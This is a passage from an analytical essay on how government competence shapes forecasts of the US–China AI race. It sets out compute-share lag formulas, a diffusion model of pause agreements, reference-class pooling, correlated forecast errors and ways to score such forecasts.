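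Copying a model's outputs has the same limit as the Soviet copying of chips, since a distiller sees the model's answers but not its training. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra who says the company also distils, argues that the outputs mostly provide a starting point. Larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the follower has to build that training itself.

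Staff movement probably helps China less than it helped Korea. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The theft of an AI model has no full precedent. Soviet scientists still had to build the bomb that their spies described, whereas a stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips. But the thief gets only one model, and with the front-runner improving by 14 index points a year, the thief would fall behind within months unless it could also train the next model.

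The biggest difference from the precedents is that AI can do research that helps build its successor, which a bomb cannot. The closest parallel is the learning curve in chip factories. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1%, according to Huxiu, and AI agents do 5.7 working days of work each day for the average OpenAI researcher. If better AI doubled the front-runner's pace and weaker AI raised the follower's by half, the follower would move at 0.75 times the front-runner's speed. A seven-month lag would then grow to 11 months over an amount of progress that takes the front-runner a year. Chinese researchers can also use American models, so some of this help crosses borders.

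### Two years or twenty

Even Japan's memory makers, the fastest of the successful chip programmes, took five years, which is longer than the storyline of *AI 2027*. Within two or three years, the main thing a competent Chinese government could do is pool the chips it already has. Raising the largest project's share of the country's compute from 30% to 67% would give it 2.2 times as much compute, equal to about ten months of growth at the current rate. If model lags keep their present proportion to compute lags (7 to 26), that would cut the model lag by about three months. In lithography, by contrast, China would reach commercial EUV production in 2037 if it matched ASML's pace and in 2049 if it moved at half that pace.

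State competence therefore moves short forecasts by months and long ones by a decade or more. If AI research speeds up as much as the AI Futures Project expects, even a three-month difference could decide who finishes first. Deciding quickly also matters more when time is short. Government B, in the earlier invented example, spent three years noticing, deciding and gathering resources, so it would miss a three-year race.

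Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks China's strengths would count much sooner. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he argues that China has a clear path to compete once its leadership takes advanced AI seriously. In his view, 7 nm chips are good enough if a country makes enough of them, and China can steal the methods it lacks and build power stations far faster than the United States. China's talent is also spread across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese companies, and CAISI noticed the same growing depth in November 2025. If these companies try different approaches, one of them is more likely to find a breakthrough.

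Compute is the weak point in this argument. Dozens of companies share a tenth of the world's chips, and the more companies there are, the less compute each has for experiments. Cheap electricity lets a country run inefficient chips, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two to three years and is much less sure about later, when Chinese factories may have caught up. Aschenbrenner's case would be stronger if an electricity shortage held American companies back. Through autumn 2026, the rate at which the world added AI capacity was still doubling every nine months.

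## How should a forecaster put state competence into a model?

A scenario in which a government mobilises "effectively" combines several guesses. The word may mean that the government acts soon, that it puts most of the country's chips into one project, or that the engineers use those chips well. Each guess changes an AI forecast by a different amount, and nobody can check the combined statement afterwards. A forecaster can replace "effectively" with five quantities.

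| Quantity | Definition | Rough starting range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of mobilising | Chance that a government commits large resources to one AI project by a given date | 10–60% by 2035 for the United States |
| Delay before results | Time from that decision to a working project | One to three times the planned time |
| Concentration share | Fraction of the country's AI compute that goes to its largest project | 10–90% |
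| Efficiency of use | Progress per unit of compute, relative to the front-runner's | 0.5–1, plus a chance of outright failure |
| Speed ratio | Time the front-runner needed divided by the time the follower needs | 0.3–1.1 |

### Where the ranges come from

The best evidence on the probability of mobilising is the IAPS workshop's estimate of a 34% chance of a government-led American project, with an interval of 11–61%. A scenario also needs a date. If 34% is roughly the chance of mobilising between 2027 and 2035, and the chance is the same every year, it is about 4.5% a year, or 9% by the end of 2028. A constant chance is too simple, because several governments decided to build a nuclear bomb just after a shock. A forecaster should therefore raise the annual figure sharply after one. The workshop did not cover China. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use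 AI across the economy and are not aiming for general AI, which is a reason to start with a low probability there too.

The delay's distribution should have a much longer upper tail than lower tail. Completed rocket programmes typically took about as long as planned, completed airliner programmes took 1.8 times as long, and other programmes never finished. A political leader's decision may not start the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which is about US–China talks on AI safety, argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise the next steps, a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Clancy and Naugle (2026) point to physical causes of delay in *AI Sovereignty*. A country needs chips, electricity, water and trained staff, which take different amounts of time to add, so a government with plenty of chips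 may still have to wait for a power supply. They don't estimate these delays.

Current data are a better guide to the concentration share than past programmes, because bomb projects did not compete with commercial users for uranium as AI projects do for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 25% of the world's AI compute. But much of that is unavailable to Google's AI laboratory, because Google rents it out or needs it elsewhere (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If the two estimates describe roughly the same time, OpenAI has 8–9% of the world's compute and about 12% of America's. A Chinese project with 67% of its country's compute would have nearly six times OpenAI's share of national compute.

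The evidence is weakest for efficiency of use. This term should cover only how well engineers use the compute, since weaker chips already count as less compute. A forecaster should also assign a separate probability to the project producing almost nothing, as Iraq's bomb project did.

The speed ratio has the best record. Its geometric mean is about 0.6 across eight follower programmes: the Soviet, British, French and Chinese bomb projects, China's first crewed spaceflight, SMIC's move from 7 nm to 5 nm, Japan's memory chips, and China's AI models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If other programmes vary as much as these, about two thirds will have ratios between 0.3 and 1.1. The average for all attempts is probably lower, because abandoned projects have no ratio.

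A forecaster should not apply all five quantities to the same stretch of time. Slow procurement and wasted resources already lowered the speed ratios of past programmes, so adding a delay and an efficiency penalty to such a ratio counts the same weakness twice. For a race of two or three years, the first four quantities are enough. For something like lithography, which takes a decade or more, the forecast depends mostly on the probability of mobilising and the speed ratio.

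### From compute shares to months

In a short race, the concentration share and the efficiency of use determine how much useful compute each side's largest project has. Let R be the front-runner's compute divided by the follower's, and suppose both grow g-fold a year. The front-runner had the follower's present amount of compute this long ago:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If g is 4, a value chosen for illustration, compute doubles every six months, so each doubling of R adds six months to the lag. The table applies the formula to the shares in *Why America Wins* (75% of the world's compute in the United States, 15% in China), with the leading American project at 17.5%, the middle of its range.

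| Case | US project | Chinese project | R | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's figures | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 | 5 months |
| China puts 30% of its compute into one project | 17.5% | 4.5% | 3.9 | 12 months |
| China puts in 90% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 1.3 | 2 months |
| US puts in half | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 | 11 months |
| US puts in half, China 90% | 37.5% | 13.5% | 2.8 | 9 months |

Setting the American project's share at 15% and 20% gives lags of 3.5 and six months, so the compute shares alone imply nearly the same lag as the three to six months that the AI Futures Project forecasts. Raising China's concentration share from 30% to 90% changes the lag by ten months, but an American decision to concentrate would more than cancel the effect of a Chinese one.

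A forecaster can include efficiency by multiplying each project's compute by its efficiency before dividing one by the other. If the Chinese project got half as much progress from each unit of compute as the American one, the five-month lag would become 11 months. Slower growth also lengthens every lag, because the same ratio takes longer to build up. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the five-month lag becomes seven months and the 12-month lag becomes 18.

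### What the formula leaves out

The formula estimates when the front-runner had as much compute as the follower has now, which can be much earlier than when it had a model as good as the follower's. In 2025 the AI Futures Project put OpenAI at 5–10% of world compute and DeepSeek at barely 1%. With a compute ratio of 7.5, the formula gives a lag of 17 months, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven. Copying probably explains much of the difference. A forecaster who treats the result as a model lag will therefore usually overestimate how far behind the follower is.

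Talent is missing too. The AI Futures Project doubts that it matters much, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It estimates that a thousand times as many researchers, all of them AI systems as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, and concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make little difference. But if each doubling of the workforce sped up progress by the same factor, four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. That is not obviously negligible, though the true figure is lower if much of the 25-fold gain came from the quality of the AI researchers rather than their number.

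The shares can also change for reasons unrelated to Chinese competence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an American decision to loosen chip exports could advance China's AI compute by two to three years in 2026 alone. The formula also assumes that both projects grow at the same rate and split their compute between research and customers in the same way, and that AI does not speed up its owner's research.

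### A follower that learns from the front-runner

The economist Li Gan includes the most important of these omissions. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival AI powers could keep an agreement to pause. In the model, the follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and the gap is the difference in capability between the follower and the front-runner. Each month the follower closes a share δ of the gap by learning from the front-runner, which Gan calls diffusion.

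Gan's model assumes a six-month starting lag, rather than deriving it from compute, and assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch a front-runner that stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and China's catch-up time at about a year, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less to learn from the front-runner as the gap closes, and eventually has only its own research to rely on. To match both figures, 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from diffusion.

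In a simpler version with constant speeds, a follower that keeps pace with a front-runner moving at speed v has a lag of (1 − a/v) ÷ δ months, where a is the speed its own research supplies and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month. If its own research supplies 20% of its progress and it closes 13.3% of the gap each month, the lag is six months. Suppose its government then doubles the project's compute. Gan assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the pace, so doubling it raises the speed of the follower's own research by 41%, from 20% to 28% of v. The lag falls by 0.6 months, to 5.4, whereas the compute formula gives a fall of six months.

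The two methods agree when diffusion is zero. Gan calculates that a follower would then need half the front-runner's compute to stay six months behind, and the formula gives the same answer for R = 2 and g = 4. The methods therefore disagree about how much a follower learns from its rival. Gan's 81% is calculated from a lag and a catch-up time, not measured. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a lag of four months would imply 94% and a lag of eight months 58%.

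The 81% figure may also be too high for China. It implies that the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7% of the front-runner's compute would, whereas DeepSeek had roughly an eighth of OpenAI's compute. In the constant-speed version, a follower with an eighth of the compute and a six-month lag would supply 35% of its own progress, and doubling its compute would cut the lag to 4.6 months. That suggests a gain of one or two months, well short of the six months the formula gives.

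A government's reaction time also matters in Gan's model. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the time a follower would need to catch up by secretly breaking the agreement falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. With Gan's illustrative gains and losses, both governments would willingly keep the agreement until about month 19 if the front-runner could restart its programme immediately. If a slow bureaucracy delayed the restart by two months, they would keep it only until about month 11.

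### Moving an estimate towards its reference class

A new programme has a short record, and a short record can mislead. Partial pooling moves the programme's own estimate part of the way towards the average of its reference class. The weight on the programme's own record is

weight = b² ÷ (b² + e²)

where b is how much programmes in the class vary and e is how uncertain the programme's own estimate is, both on a logarithmic scale.

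China's EUV project had a speed ratio of about 2 if counted from 2021, but about 1 if counted from 2015. A forecaster might use 2 and allow for an error of a factor of two either way, which makes e equal to ln(2), or 0.69. The eight follower programmes average 0.6 and vary by a factor of about 1.9, which makes b equal to ln(1.9), or 0.64. The weight on the project's own record is then 0.46, and the pooled ratio is about 1.05. With a 12-year gap after the 2025 prototype, using the pooled ratio instead of 2 moves the forecast for commercial production from 2031 to 2036, with a two-thirds range of 2032 to 2043. If the project's record still implied a ratio of 2 in 2030, and the uncertainty had shrunk to a factor of 1.3, the weight would rise to 0.86 and the pooled ratio to 1.7.

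The same idea works for probabilities. None of China's four chip programmes reached the frontier within ten years, but two of the other five state-led programmes did (40%). China's record alone gives a probability of zero, which is too confident after four attempts. Partial pooling adds k imaginary cases with a 40% success rate to the four real ones, where

k = (1 − country share) ÷ country share

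and the country share is how much of the variation between programmes depends on the country. The nuclear programmes suggested about a third, which makes k equal to 2 and gives China a 13% chance. The small aerospace sample suggested 4%, which makes k equal to 24 and gives 34%. A forecaster who thinks competence is a national trait should therefore weigh China's past failures heavily, and one who thinks it belongs to the programme should mostly ignore them.

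### Errors that go together

Suppose a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 about each of three things: China's share of world compute, its concentration share and its efficiency. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2, which is six months of lag at fourfold annual growth. If all three errors go in the same direction, they multiply to 3.4, or more than ten months. That could easily happen, because the forecaster probably based all three estimates on the same picture of the Chinese state.

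A government that forces rival companies to merge may raise the concentration share but lower efficiency, because engineers have to combine incompatible chips and work with teams they distrust. These effects partly offset each other. If China tripled its concentration share from 30% to 90% but lost half its efficiency, the lag would fall from 12 months to eight. Without the loss of efficiency, it would fall to two.

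Governments also react to one another. Suppose China has a 30% chance of putting 90% of its chips into one project, and the United States has a 25% chance of putting half of its chips into one. By the formula, the lag falls below six months only if China concentrates its chips this way and the United States does not. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of that is 22.5%. If each government is more likely to concentrate its chips when the other does, so that both do so 15% of the time, the chance falls to 15%.

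A simple simulation can handle this. Each run draws one value for the government's general competence, draws the five quantities around that value, and then calculates the lag or the date. A few thousand runs give the forecaster a range that reflects the shared errors.

### How writers misuse the assumption

The easiest mistake is to give a government whatever competence the plot needs. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman makes this complaint about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. He says the plan gives each government the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly commanding its industry as China does and China accepting American-style audits. Friedman argues that state capacity is specific to tasks, so a government that is good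 at directing companies and allocating electricity may be bad at letting outsiders inspect its work, however frightened it is.

The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Friedman reports that its writers individually give the plan only a 3–15% chance. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. These estimates rebut the charge that the writers expect the plan to happen, but they don't show which government tasks make it unlikely. A policymaker would need to know that to improve the plan's chances.

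Another mistake is to assume that a rival makes no errors. *Why America Wins* makes a generous assumption about China. A reader who treats that assumption as a central estimate will expect a lag of five months, whereas a 30% concentration share would give 12 months. Writers can avoid this by also showing the result with the rival at the weak end of the range, and by doing the same for their own government.

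Forecasters can also explain failures away. If a Chinese chip programme misses its target, they can blame export controls, and if it succeeds, they can credit the state. Both explanations may be right, but the estimate of Chinese competence then never falls. People who blame every delay in the American Moon programme on its budget protect their estimate of NASA in the same way. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down in advance which result would lower the estimate and by how much, and by setting the ranges for competence before they write the scenario's plot. If the plot then needs a value outside its range, they can keep the value and state its probability.

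### Indicators to track

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends combining scenario planning with explicit probabilities and carefully worded questions. Under *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, forecasters ask about the factors that are both uncertain and important to the decision. By that rule, the concentration share comes first in US–China forecasts. The table gives example questions.

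| Quantity | Indicator | Question with a checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of mobilising | Mergers, emergency laws, a single programme head | Will two of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot merge their model development by the end of 2027? |
| Delay before results | Announced and actual opening dates of data centres | Will a named site reach half its planned capacity within a year of the announced date? |
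| Concentration share | Estimates of each developer's compute | Will any Chinese developer use more than 3% of world AI compute at the end of 2027? |
| Efficiency of use | Model lag compared with compute lag | Will CAISI put the best Chinese model less than six months behind at the end of 2027? |
| Speed ratio | Dates of matching milestones | Will SMIC still be using Aishengna's lithography machines in production at the end of 2027? |

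Data for the concentration share have recently improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tracker, launched in September, that estimates how much compute five of the world's top developers use for research, training and serving customers, with a 90% interval for each estimate. A forecaster would also need comparable estimates for Chinese companies, which may be harder to get.

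Forecasters already make scorable predictions about catching up. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65–80%, that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027, and named chip supply as the most likely obstacle. The State of AI Report made a prediction about Chinese models leading public rankings, to be graded in October 2026.

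### Scoring the forecasts

The psychologist Barbara Mellers argued at a National Academies event that American intelligence agencies need a numerical measure of accuracy to judge new analytic methods. For yes/no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Sentinel's 73% forecast will score 0.07 if a Chinese model reaches 160 in time and 0.53 if none does.

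For delays, shares and speed ratios, the forecaster can measure error as the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to result. A forecast of 12 months for something that took 24 then counts as equally wrong as a forecast of 24 months for something that took 12. The forecaster can also check how often results fall inside the stated ranges. If ranges meant to contain two-thirds of results contain only a third, they are too narrow.

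The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) offers a useful method for scoring a whole scenario. It compares each prediction with what happened, estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, and adjusts later dates to match. By early 2026, progress on the quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project averaged within categories before combining them because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Without that step, the mean would have been 75%. Government competence needs its own category for the same reason, since a dozen easy technical predictions will otherwise outweigh a wrong prediction about a ministry.

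The pace of technology and the pace of government also need separate multipliers. If technology advances at 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its events takes about 18 months. A government whose delays stay the same then has six extra months to act, so the same level of competence achieves more.

A few results are weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent questions, the share that come true will typically differ from 70% by about ten percentage points through chance alone. Halving that difference takes about 80 questions, and few governments start enough technology programmes to supply them. Forecasters can reach that number faster by asking about intermediate steps, such as site openings, chip deliveries and appointments, in several countries at once.
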